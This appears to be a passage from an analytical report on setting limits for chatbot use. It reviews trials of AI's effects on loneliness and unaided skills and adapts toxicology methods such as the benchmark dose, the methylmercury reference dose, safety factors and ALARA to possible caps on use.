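Adjusting for the time people chose to spend can also bias a randomized comparison. The first version of the paper compared voice and text users after adjusting for daily use, and reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent. But voice itself made people talk longer, with text users averaging 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaging 6.16. So a text user who talks for six minutes is keener than most text users, while a voice user who does the same is typical. If keen users tend to be lonelier for other reasons, text will look worse than voice even when the two have the same effect. The revised paper reports no significant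 effects of the randomized conditions.

Researchers could avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day. They would also have to decide what the comparison group should do instead. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. If the comparison group had done nothing, the companion might have looked worryingly addictive.

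### Paying users to stop

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. The participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and detected ChatGPT messages that participants sent from other devices.

During the study, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The margins of error are wide (roughly 0.01 to 0.19 and 0.03 to 0.30), so these figures do not show that the benefit grew. People in the fourteen-day group also met others in person more often, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

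The benefit may have lasted because participants had picked up new social habits, or because they were still using AI less. They reported using it less, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared show no significant difference. Dropout also differed between the groups. In the fourteen-day group, 86% completed the two weeks, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the longer break came with an $80 bonus and the shorter one with less than $6. The researchers got similar results when they reweighted the data to account for the uneven dropout. But they could not hide from participants which group they were in, and people who expect a break to help may report feeling less lonely.

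The longer break reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the size of the reduction did not depend on how much time they spent on AI each day. We would expect this pattern if the harm builds up over years, although early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

People who stop using AI have already arranged their lives around it, so we can't infer that giving ChatGPT to non-users for two weeks would make them lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten frequent users who were asked to work without language models for four days. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and many found ordinary web searches laborious. They felt they were burdening other people by asking for help, though some who did ask found it more useful than asking a chatbot. Someone who had never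 used a chatbot would not have had to make these adjustments.

A short break also cannot undo damage that takes longer to repair. Suppose three years of chatbot use makes a man lonelier by 0.30 standard deviations: 0.10 because chatting takes up his evenings, and 0.20 because some of his friendships have lapsed. Two weeks without the chatbot will free his evenings but probably won't revive the friendships. A trial would measure an effect of 0.10 and miss two-thirds of the harm. It could also overstate the harm if being paid to take a break makes him more sociable for a short time.

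Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users. Even so, an abstention trial is a better guide than a trial that introduces AI to new users if a regulator wants to restrict people who already use it, because it tests the change the restriction would cause.

### Unaided performance after practice with AI

To test for lost skills, researchers can let people practise with AI and then test them without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) did this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The trial randomly assigned about fifty classes to practise maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to give hints but not answers, or only their books and notes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, students reviewed a topic, practised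 it and then sat an exam without help.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. The 17% drop was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and according to Bastani and colleagues the students did not notice it. The ordinary chatbot gave correct answers only about half the time, but the researchers attribute the drop mainly to students asking it for solutions instead of working them out. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so copying from them is even easier.

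*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reported losses after a single session of 10 to 15 minutes. In three online experiments with 1,222 participants, one group could use GPT-5 while working through a series of problems, then lost access without warning for the last three. The other group worked without AI throughout. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

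| Experiment | Final problems solved: AI group | Control group | Final problems skipped: AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but participants with AI could pass this check by copying answers. The check therefore excluded 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a test before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

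In that second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect motivation, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand. The Turkish trial makes a causal explanation more likely, because its researchers randomly assigned the version of the chatbot.

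Neither trial shows that people lost an ability they already had. The control groups practised unaided and the AI groups mostly did not, so the AI groups may simply have learned less. A student can make up for one missed practice session much more easily than for three years of them. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, and they say they do not know whether the effect lasts or builds up with daily use.

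Longer trials are feasible when the aim is to improve learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers tested them with 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. The tools improved learning, so a cap on hours of use that treated them like ordinary chatbots could do harm.

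### From four weeks to three years

Suppose a trial finds that using a chatbot for essays for four weeks lowers a student's unaided writing score by 0.02 standard deviations. Three years contain 39 four-week periods. If each period adds the same loss and the student never recovers any of it, the total loss is 39 × 0.02, or 0.78 standard deviations. Anyone who simply multiplies a short-term effect is assuming this full accumulation.

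Recovery would make the total much smaller. The student still writes by hand in class, and this practice might restore a fifth of her accumulated loss every four weeks. Habituation would also reduce the total. She might change her habits most in the first month and less in each later one, so that every period adds a fifth less than the one before. With these figures, recovery and habituation both give

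total loss = 0.02 × (1 − 0.8³⁹) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.10

Liu and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that each time people hand over a task, working unaided may feel harder by comparison, making them more likely to hand over the next one. If this made each period's loss 5% larger than the one before, the three-year total would be about 2.3 standard deviations.

| What happens after the first four weeks | Loss after three years | Loss a year after she stops |
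|---|---|---|
| Every period adds 0.02 and nothing comes back | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| A fifth of the accumulated loss comes back each period | 0.10 | less than 0.01 |
| Each period adds a fifth less than the last | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Each period adds 5% more than the last | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Recovery and habituation produce the same losses while the student uses the chatbot and differ only after she stops. With recovery, most of the loss would reverse, so a school could wait for clear evidence of harm before acting. With habituation, the loss is permanent and mostly occurs in the first few months, so a limit would have to apply from the start.

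Projecting a measured trend forward is no safer than multiplying an effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress, measured on a scale with a maximum of 100, grew about 0.9 points a week faster with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. At that rate, the difference would exceed 140 points after three years.

A null result can also mislead. The interval that Kirk and colleagues report for emotional health easily includes a harm of 0.02 standard deviations in four weeks, which would grow to 0.78 if it accumulated fully. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Few academic teams could recruit that many, but a large AI company could.

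Selective dropout distorts the four-week figure before any extrapolation. Suppose 10% of the chatbot group leave the trial after losing 0.10 standard deviations each, while those who stay lose 0.02. The measured loss is 0.02, but the true average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.028. With full accumulation over three years, the total loss is 1.09 rather than 0.78. If those who left did so out of boredom and had lost nothing, the true average is 0.018 and the total 0.70.

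Dropout becomes a bigger problem as trials get longer. About 9% of participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues left within four weeks, at similar rates in every group. At that pace, 30% would remain after a year and 3% after three years. The one-year figure is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues kept only 37% of their Character.AI users for about a year. A quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots, so a three-year total that assumes continuous use would also overstate a typical user's exposure. Researchers should keep surveying people who quit the chatbot and pay them as much as those who continue.

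Making a trial somewhat longer does little to show which pattern holds. After twelve weeks, the student would have lost 0.060 standard deviations with full accumulation and 0.049 with recovery or habituation, a difference almost no trial could detect. After a year, the losses would be 0.26 and 0.09, which a large trial could distinguish. To separate recovery from habituation, the researchers would then have to remove the chatbot and test the students again some months later. A trial that randomizes whether a homework assistant gives answers or hints could follow this plan.

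## From a dose-response curve to a starting value for a limit

Suppose the evidence eventually shows that drafting homework with a chatbot weakens unaided writing. To cap hours of use, an evaluator still needs the dose-response curve, which shows how the loss changes with each extra hour. She also has to choose a point on that curve as the starting value, which she will later reduce by a safety margin.

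### Four curve shapes

Students who draft with a chatbot for 20 hours a week might, for example, score 10 points lower than they otherwise would. Their loss at 2 hours a week depends on the shape of the curve:

- A threshold curve runs flat at zero up to some dose, here 8 hours, and then climbs.
- A linear curve without a threshold climbs from the first minute, and every hour adds the same loss.
- A saturating curve climbs steeply at first and then levels off. A student who has already stopped writing her own first drafts has little practice left to lose.
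- A non-monotone curve dips below zero, which means a benefit, before it climbs into harm. A few hours of feedback might improve her writing, while 20 hours might leave her no time to write.

| Shape | Points lost at h hours a week | 2 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 up to 8 hours, then (h − 8) × 10/12 | 0 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Linear | h/2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Saturating | 12h/(h + 4) | 4 | 8.6 | 10 |
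| Non-monotone | h²/20 − h/2 | gain of 0.8 | 0 | 10 |

All four curves have the same value at 20 hours, but they support different caps. For a student who uses her full allowance, lowering the cap from 10 hours to 2 would save 4.6 points on the saturating curve and 1.7 on the threshold curve. On the non-monotone curve, lowering it to 2 hours would gain her 0.8 points, but lowering it to 5 would gain her about 1.3.

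Researchers usually have their best data at high doses, where effects are large enough to detect. If the true curve is linear, the loss at 2 hours is a tenth of the loss at 20, and a study needs about 100 times as many students to detect it. Measuring heavy use and extending the curve downwards takes fewer students, but many curves fit the high-dose data about equally well and diverge at lower doses. Toxicologists had this problem with chemicals that cause cancer by damaging genes. Schlatter (2023), in *EFSA's use of the BMD approach*, recalls that mathematical models of low doses gave results that differed by orders of magnitude. The scientific committee of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had serious reservations about relying on these models.

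Even good data at low doses may not show whether individuals have thresholds. If ten students had sharp thresholds at one, two, and so on up to ten hours a week, the share harmed would rise by a tenth with each hour, in a straight line from zero, although no student's own curve would be straight. COMEAP (2022), the committee that advises the British government on air pollution and health, says that studies of fine particles have found no threshold for whole populations, but that each person may have one, which probably varies with age and health. A cap that is safe for the typical student could therefore still allow harm to the most sensitive ones.

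### The no-observed-adverse-effect level

Regulators long set limits without fitting a curve. They took the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in an experiment that produced no significant increase in harm over an unexposed group, and divided it by a safety factor. The National Research Council's *Toxicological Effects of Methylmercury* (2000) explains the NOAEL and why it has become controversial. The NOAEL's main flaw is that small studies can easily miss a real effect, so they tend to produce higher "safe" doses.

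Suppose the true loss is 0.02 standard deviations for every weekly hour, and researchers assign students to 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 hours. The true losses in the four exposed groups are 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. Even if every study happened to measure these losses exactly, the NOAEL would depend on the number of students:

| Students in each group | Smallest loss that is statistically significant | NOAEL |
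|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 10 hours |
| 400 | 0.14 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 2 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | none: even 2 hours shows harm |

A company that wanted a lenient limit would therefore have a reason to run small studies. In the EPA's 2012 guidance on the alternative method, Gaylor, Gift and colleagues show that if none of 10 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 31%. If none of 50 falls ill, it could be as high as 7%.

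The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect of a warmer chatbot on emotional health, so its warmest setting could count as a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) for that outcome. But the result is also compatible with a loss of 0.05 standard deviations in a month. The NOAEL is also limited to the doses the researchers tested, and it has no accepted definition for cohort studies, in which people's exposure varies continuously instead of falling into groups.

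### The benchmark dose

In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed choosing the size of the harm first and then finding the dose that causes it. The procedure that Gaylor and colleagues describe has five main steps:

1. Select an outcome that changes with dose.
2. Choose the benchmark response, the smallest effect that will count as a harm for setting the limit.
3. Fit several curves to the data, reject those that fit badly, and compare the rest with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity.
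4. Read off the dose at which the chosen curve reaches the benchmark response. This is the benchmark dose, or BMD.
5. Calculate the lower end of its confidence interval, the BMDL, and use that as the starting value.

For an outcome that people either have or don't have, the benchmark response is usually an extra risk:

extra risk = [P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)]

Here P(d) is the share of people with the harm at dose d, and P(0) is the share with no exposure. If 10% of students who never use chatbots cannot finish an essay unaided, and 19% of those at some dose cannot, the extra risk is 0.09/0.90, or 10%, meaning that a tenth of the students who could otherwise have finished an essay unaided no longer can. Gaylor and colleagues recommend always reporting the dose for a 10% extra risk so that assessors can compare chemicals, but studies of people often use 1% as the benchmark.

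A writing score has no natural line between harmed and unharmed. Assessors can draw one at a low score, such as the score that only 5% of unexposed students fall below, and then find the dose at which the share below it has risen by the benchmark response. If scores follow a bell curve and fall in a straight line as the dose rises, the result is

BMD = σ × [Φ⁻¹(P₀ + BMR) − Φ⁻¹(P₀)] / |slope|

P₀ is the share of unexposed students below the line, BMR is the benchmark response, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and the slope is the change in score per unit of dose. Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the average. With P₀ and BMR both at 5%, the bracket is −1.28 − (−1.64), or 0.36. The benchmark dose is the dose that lowers the average score by 0.36 standard deviations, which raises the share of very low scores from 5%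 to 10%.

Suppose a study finds that unaided writing falls by 0.033 standard deviations per weekly hour, and the upper confidence bound on that loss is 0.045. The choice of benchmark response then gives very different starting values:

| Benchmark response | Fall in the average score | BMD | BMDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more students below the line | 0.09 standard deviations | 3 hours | 2 hours |
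| 5% more | 0.36 | 11 hours | 8 hours |
| 10% more | 0.61 | 18 hours | 14 hours |

When there is no better definition of harm, Gaylor and colleagues use a shift of one standard deviation. In this example, use would have to reach 30 hours a week to cause that shift, and the average student would then write worse than 84% of non-users. That threshold is far too lenient for homework. Statistics cannot determine the right row of the table, because choosing it is partly a decision about how much harm is acceptable.

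The BMDL reverses the NOAEL's perverse incentive. With a 5% benchmark response, a study a quarter of the size would have a wider confidence interval and give a BMDL of about 6 hours instead of 8. A study four times as large would give about 9. A company that believed its product was safe would therefore gain by collecting better data.

The method is still open to dispute. In European practice, *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) recommends fitting a fixed set of curves and averaging them, with more weight on those that the data support, so that the result doesn't depend on a single curve. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, formally disagreed with the guidance. According to meeting minutes published by EFSA (2024), RIVM objected that the new software and its predecessor give different benchmark doses.

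Benchmark methods also generally assume that harm never falls as exposure rises, which may be false for chatbots. On the non-monotone curve above, students do best at 5 hours a week. The benchmark dose is 11.7 hours if the benchmark response is a loss of 1 point compared with non-users, but 9.5 hours if the 1-point loss is measured against students at the best dose. An evaluator would have to choose the comparison before fitting the curve.

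### Methylmercury

The limit on methylmercury is probably the closest precedent for a limit on deskilling. Methylmercury builds up in fish and can harm a child's brain before birth. At ordinary levels it lowers test scores slightly, but no doctor could attribute the loss in a particular child to mercury, and a trial would be unethical. The EPA based its 1995 limit on 81 Iraqi children whose mothers ate bread made from mercury-treated grain. Congress then ordered a review by the National Research Council, which recommended using three newer cohorts from populations that eat fish.

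| Cohort | Children | Measured harm? | BMDLs, parts per million in the mother's hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faroe Islands | about 900, tested at 7 | yes | 10 to 15 |
| New Zealand | 237, tested at 6 | yes | 4 to 6 |
| Seychelles | 779, tested up to 5½ | no | 17 to 25 |

The Faroese team used tests of specific abilities, including attention, finger tapping, memory for word lists, and the Boston Naming Test, in which children name pictures. The other two teams relied more on broad tests of intelligence and language. The New Zealand study found harm with such tests, so they don't by themselves explain why the Seychelles study found none. The Faroese children had also taken in PCBs, another group of toxic chemicals, but the mercury results were much the same among children with little PCB exposure. The pattern of exposure also differed in the Faroes, where people ate whale meat as well as fish,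 and the populations may differ genetically.

Chance explains part of the conflict. The Seychelles study had only about a 50% probability of detecting effects as small as most of those found in the Faroes, although it should have detected effects as large as New Zealand's. The New Zealand results, however, became statistically significant only after analysts left out one child, whose mother had four times as much mercury in her hair as anyone else in the study. The National Research Council thought this exclusion reasonable because eating local fish did not easily explain such a high level.

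The council compared the slopes of the three studies instead of counting which ones were significant. Even when a study's fitted line shows no harm, the end of its confidence interval nearest to harm gives a BMDL, so the Seychelles study had one for every test. The council warned against basing a limit on a single study with no visible effect, and chose the Faroese cohort because it was large and other researchers had examined it thoroughly.

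EPA's *Methylmercury (MeHg)* (1987, revised 2001) gives the rest of the derivation. EPA set the cutoff at the lowest 5% of children, who generally have serious difficulty with the ability in question, and set the benchmark response at a further 5% of children falling below that cutoff. Exposure at the benchmark dose would therefore double the number of children below it. On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15, that corresponds to an average loss of about 5.4 points.

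Fitting a straight line gave BMDLs of 46 parts per billion of mercury in blood for attention, 58 for picture naming and 79 for finger tapping. EPA's summary gives the range as 46 to 79 in the mother's blood, but the researchers measured blood from the umbilical cord, and EPA assumed mercury levels were equal in both. The range leaves out the memory test, whose BMDL was 103.

A limit on food has to refer to what the mother eats, so EPA converted blood levels into daily intake:

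d = (c × b × V) / (A × f × bw)

The top line is the amount of mercury that leaves the blood each day: the concentration c, times the fraction b that the body eliminates daily (0.014), times the volume of blood V (5 litres). When levels are steady, the same amount must enter. The bottom line allows for the share of mercury that the gut absorbs, A (0.95), the share of this that reaches the blood, f (0.059), and body weight, bw (67 kg). For picture naming the calculation is

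d = (58 × 0.014 × 5) / (0.95 × 0.059 × 67) = 1.08 micrograms per kilogram per day

The other two tests give 0.86 and 1.47. EPA divided these intakes by 10, mainly to allow for differences between people, and arrived at a reference dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per day. A 67 kg woman would reach it by eating about 65 grams a week of the fish sold in New Zealand's fish-and-chip shops around 1980, which averaged 0.72 parts per million of mercury.

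EPA was reassured that most tests, and a combined analysis of all three cohorts, "converged" on 0.1. Some of that agreement comes from rounding, because the results that EPA reports as 0.1 range from 0.06 to 0.15 before rounding. That is still a narrow range for a quantity whose uncertainty EPA puts at perhaps a factor of ten.

The shape of the curve mattered much more. The Faroese cohort had no unexposed children, and most of the data lay between 2 and 20 parts per million in hair. In that range, a straight line, a square-root curve and a logarithmic curve fitted about equally well. Below that range the curves diverged, because the logarithmic curve assumes that going from 1 to 2 parts per million does as much damage as going from 10 to 20. *Benchmark dose calculations of methylmercury-associated neurobehavioural deficits* (2000) reports that the logarithmic curve tended to fit better for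 attention, language and verbal memory, and that the lowest BMDLs averaged about 5 parts per billion. Applying the same conversion to that figure and dividing by 10 would give a limit of about 0.01, a tenth of the one EPA adopted.

The National Research Council and EPA chose the straight line because they knew of no biological reason for mercury to be most potent at the lowest doses. That was a reasonable judgment, but the data could not confirm it. Three EPA scientists, Rice, Schoeny and Mahaffey, stress in *Methods and Rationale for Derivation of a Reference Dose for Methylmercury* (2003) that a BMDL is not a threshold. The Faroese data showed no sign of one, and the associations remained when the team left out every mother with more than 10 parts per million of mercury in her hair. Rice and colleagues add that cord blood contains on average about 1.7 times as much mercury as the mother's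 blood. Correcting for this would lower the limit to 0.06.

### Fine particles in air

The World Health Organization used a different method for particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, which come from sources such as engines and fires. Instead of choosing a size of harm and finding its dose, its panel looked for the lowest concentrations at which studies could still support a link with deaths. In its guidelines, WHO (2021) describes eight steps:

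1. Estimate the risk. A review of 25 studies found that long-term mortality rises by 8% for every extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre, with signs of a steeper rise at low levels.
2. Find the lowest exposures in the data. For each study the panel took the 5th percentile, the level below which only one participant in twenty lived. The five lowest were 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 4.8 and 6.7.
3. Choose the smallest increase in harm that matters. The panel counted any increase in mortality.
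4. Average the five levels to get a starting point. The mean is 4.2.
5. Repeat the exercise for deaths from particular causes, such as lung cancer.
6. Check whether weak studies are driving the result.
7. Add newer studies. They left the estimate unchanged.
8. Reconsider whether the link is causal. The panel kept the earlier judgment that it is, or probably is.

Two of the five studies do not fit this method well. The study with a level of 6.7 found no effect on mortality, and the study with a level of 4.8 found no evidence of an effect below 8. The panel therefore repeated the calculation without them and reports a mean of 4.9. The three remaining levels average only 3.2, so the panel must have added other studies. Including the next two on its list, at 7.1 and 7.8, gives 4.9. The panel concluded that the data supported a guideline of no more than 5 micrograms per cubic metre, half the previous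 value of 10.

Studies that found no effect at low levels thus helped to lower the first average because their participants breathed fairly clean air. According to the check, this made little difference here, but the averaging step uses only the pollution levels where people lived and ignores the slope of the curve. As more researchers study clean places, the starting point will fall even if the estimated danger of each microgram stays the same. COMEAP therefore warns against reading the guideline as a level below which pollution has no effect. The guideline marks roughly where the evidence becomes less certain, and cleaner air would probably still save lives.

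The method would give absurd starting points if applied to chatbots. Common Sense Media found that 14% of children aged 9 to 17 do not use AI. In a cohort like that, the 5th percentile of use is zero, so the starting point would be zero hours. If chatbots became universal and even light users spent an hour a day on them, the starting point would rise to an hour a day, even though that hour would be no safer than before. The panel's third step would not work for chatbots either. Any increase in deaths is harmful, but a tiny fall in writing scores may be acceptable in exchange for better work.

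### Data that exist for AI

| Method | Data it needs | Nearest data for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NOAEL | Groups at several fixed doses, and an unexposed group | Kirk and colleagues tested five levels of warmth, but everyone used a chatbot |
| Benchmark dose | An effect that grows with dose, measured at several doses, preferably with one near the benchmark response | The trials of unaided performance compared AI with no AI, without varying the hours |
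| Benchmark dose from cohorts, as for methylmercury | A reliable measure of each person's dose, tests years later, and data on confounders | Cohorts of adults followed for about a year, with questionnaires on mood and loneliness |
| Lowest studied exposures, as for fine particles | Many cohorts, a largely settled causal link, and the range of exposure in each | None |

In the depression survey by Perlis and colleagues, the heaviest users scored no higher than other daily users, and curve-fitting cannot make up for the missing data at lower doses. Gaylor and colleagues describe data in which every dose has about the same response. All of the change must then occur below the lowest dose, and the benchmark dose could be just under it or many times smaller. They advise collecting data at lower doses, but that would help here only if AI caused the difference in depression scores.

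The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to a toxicologist's design, but its results are hard to use. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, which violates the assumption that more exposure does at least as much harm as less. Emotional health showed no trend. An evaluator could still calculate a BMDL from the edge of the confidence interval, as analysts did for the Seychelles study. However, the National Research Council's warning about relying on one negative study would apply.

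In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A loss of that size would raise the share of students below the 5% line to about 7.4%. That increase is smaller than the benchmark response EPA used for methylmercury, though many teachers would consider the loss serious. Because the trial tested only one amount of chatbot practice, it cannot show whether half as much would have done half the damage.

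Some children still do not use chatbots, so researchers can measure the unexposed end of the curve instead of extrapolating to it as they did with mercury, provided they separate children who never started from those who quit. But mercury researchers could measure dose from hair and cord blood, without relying on anyone's memory. They could also combine cohorts from different decades because methylmercury had not changed, whereas two cohorts of chatbot users recruited three years apart would have used very different products.

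A trial designed for the benchmark method does not have to be very large if the benchmark response is large. Gaylor and colleagues cite simulations of animal studies in which dose placement often mattered more than the number of animals. Results were most precise when two doses produced a visible effect, one of them close to the benchmark response. Researchers who expected a benchmark dose of around 11 hours a week could assign schools to caps of 0, 5, 11 and 20 hours, and devote fewer resources to groups in between.

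Until such data exist, an evaluator can use a rough starting value to calculate a margin of exposure instead of setting a limit. This margin, described by More and colleagues, is the starting value divided by people's actual exposure. European assessors use it when the evidence is too weak to set a limit, and for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging genes. With a starting value of 8 hours a week, a student who drafts with a chatbot for 4 hours a week has a margin of 2, and one who drafts with it for 40 minutes has a margin of 12. A school could help the first student before the second without declaring either amount safe.

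## Safety margins and precautionary defaults

A starting value of eight hours a week would describe only the students and the chatbot that researchers studied. Other students may be more sensitive, and three years of use may do more damage than a few months. Toxicologists allow for such gaps by dividing the starting value by uncertainty factors. When they have no starting value, they use default assumptions, which are rules adopted in advance for what to assume when evidence is missing.

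### Where the factor of 10 comes from

To set a limit for people, toxicologists traditionally take a dose that is harmless to animals and divide it by 100. Michigan State University's *Everyday Toxicology* explains that the first factor of 10 allows for people possibly being more sensitive than animals, and the second for some people being more sensitive than others. A harmless dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram in animals becomes a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram for people.

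In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, defended a hundredfold safety margin while admitting that no scientific or mathematical method could produce an exact figure. Others later split the margin into two factors of 10 and compared each with data, which mostly suggested that 10 was large enough. Each factor of 10 is therefore a convention with some evidence behind it, and assessors can replace it when they have better evidence.

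American practice adds three more factors:

| Gap in knowledge | Usual factor | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Animals to people | up to 10 | None |
| Average people to sensitive people | up to 10 | Students who are younger, lonelier or weaker at the subject |
| Short study to long exposure | up to 10 | A trial of four weeks, a limit for three years |
| Lowest harmful dose to harmless dose | up to 10 | A trial that tested one amount of use and found harm |
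| Thin database | up to 10 | Studies of writing, but none of loneliness or of children under 13 |

Assessors usually set each uncertainty factor at 1, 3 or 10. The 3 is a rounded square root of 10, so two 3s are counted as 10. Three factors of 10 and one of 3 multiply to 3,000, the maximum total that an EPA panel recommended in 2002. The panel advised against setting any limit when four gaps in the evidence each called for a factor of 10, because the evidence would then be too weak to support one.

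Multiplying cautious safety factors produces a result more cautious than any of them. Suppose each of three gaps typically requires a factor of 3 and has a 5% chance of requiring more than 10. If the gaps are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a combined factor of about 220 would be enough 95% of the time. Multiplying three factors of 10 gives 1,000, which would be enough 99.8% of the time. Whoever sets the threshold may want that much protection, but they should choose it openly.

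In *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, a memo he wrote as EPA's deputy administrator, Fotouhi (2026) makes a similar complaint about cautious assumptions "stacked on top of each other". His example is ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Critics said that EPA's value for it was at least 10,000 times lower than the levels that occur naturally in the human body. But the two cautious choices he quantifies, the shape of the curve and the use of an upper confidence limit, lowered the value by at most a factor of five, so they explain little of the gap. Natural levels are also not necessarily harmless.

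### Adapting the factors to AI

Evaluators don't need the factor for differences between animals and humans, since researchers can study chatbots directly in people. They still need the factor for sensitive people, but they can easily count sensitivity twice, because a benchmark dose from a broad sample of students already reflects the sensitive students who took part. The factor should then cover only those the study left out, such as 11-year-olds or students who dropped out after a bad experience.

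Toxicologists based the customary safety factor of 10 for short studies largely on animal experiments, in which extending a study from a few months to a lifetime usually lowered the harmless dose by a factor of two or three. Those experiments have little to do with chatbots. In the earlier example of a student's writing scores, assume that the loss is proportional to the dose. Keeping her three-year loss down to the four-week figure would then require a factor of 5 if she recovers or adjusts, 39 if every loss accumulates and 115 if the losses compound. A factor of 10 would be more than enough in the first case and much too small in the other two. Retesting students after a year would help more than debating the factor.

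An evaluator needs the factor for the lowest harmful dose only when a trial found harm and tested no lower dose, as in the Turkish trial of maths practice. With a benchmark dose, the factor is usually 1, because EPA uses the dose's lower confidence bound in place of a no-effect level. That convention is lenient for deskilling, because harm can already be present at the benchmark dose. At EPA's benchmark dose for methylmercury, the share of children with very low scores had doubled.

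Applying the database factor assumes that a missing study would reveal harm at a lower dose. That is the cautious assumption for a chemical, but a missing study of chatbots might instead reveal a benefit, so an evaluator should identify the missing study before applying the factor.

Harm thresholds for AI also require a safety factor that toxicologists never use, to cover changes between the version studied and the version on sale. No data exist to estimate this factor, and a new version may cause a kind of harm that the old one did not. Testing the new version for the suspect behaviour is safer than assuming it is at most three times worse.

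Large factors would also effectively turn any cap on hours into a ban. Dividing eight hours a week by 10 leaves 48 minutes, and dividing it by 1,000 leaves 29 seconds. Even dividing every hour of the week by 1,000 would leave only ten minutes. Chemical regulators can divide by such numbers because doses of chemicals vary enormously and people seldom lose anything by swallowing less of a pollutant.

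Going over a limit also does not mean that someone has been harmed. EPA divides a person's exposure by the reference value and calls the result a hazard quotient. If the limit were two hours, a student who drafts with a chatbot for four hours would have a quotient of 2. Her risk may be higher than that of a student at the limit, but it is not necessarily twice as high, and the quotient does not measure how likely she is to be harmed.

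### When there is no curve to divide

For radiation, regulators assume that harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. They use this linear no-threshold model because they cannot measure the risk of low doses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains the difficulty in a proposed rule of July 2026. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, and any deaths from very low doses cannot be distinguished from these. On the usual estimate, a total dose of 100 rem causes fatal cancer in about 5% of people, so 1 rem would raise the 20% to 20.05%. A study would need about ten million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

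If no dose is free of risk, a dose limit cannot mark where safety begins. Regulators therefore also require exposure to be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the limit. What counts as reasonable depends on cost. The physics institute AIP reports that the NRC's proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. Using the estimate above, that is about $10 million per death avoided.

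A rule like ALARA (as low as reasonably achievable) could help with AI because it can take effect before anyone has set a harm threshold. A company could be required to have its homework assistant write finished essays as rarely as it reasonably can, years before anyone knows how many are harmful. But the duty has to apply to the suspect behaviour. If it applied to hours of use, the company would have to discourage all use, including useful feedback.

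The linear model fits chatbots less well than it fits radiation. In 2015 petitioners asked the NRC to drop the model, arguing that a little radiation is good for people. The NRC refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for this. But in a randomized trial at 19 universities, lecturers' own AI tools improved learning, so assuming that harm rises in a straight line from zero use would already be wrong for some products.

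The threshold of toxicological concern is a default for chemicals that nobody has tested. In 1996, Munro and colleagues collected studies of 613 chemicals and sorted the chemicals into three classes by structure. In the most toxic class, 95% of the chemicals had no-effect levels above 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. That is 9 milligrams a day for a 60 kg person, and dividing by a safety factor of 100 gives a threshold of 90 micrograms a day. Assessors treat an untested chemical in this class as a low priority if people swallow less than that. Chemicals that may damage DNA have a much lower threshold.

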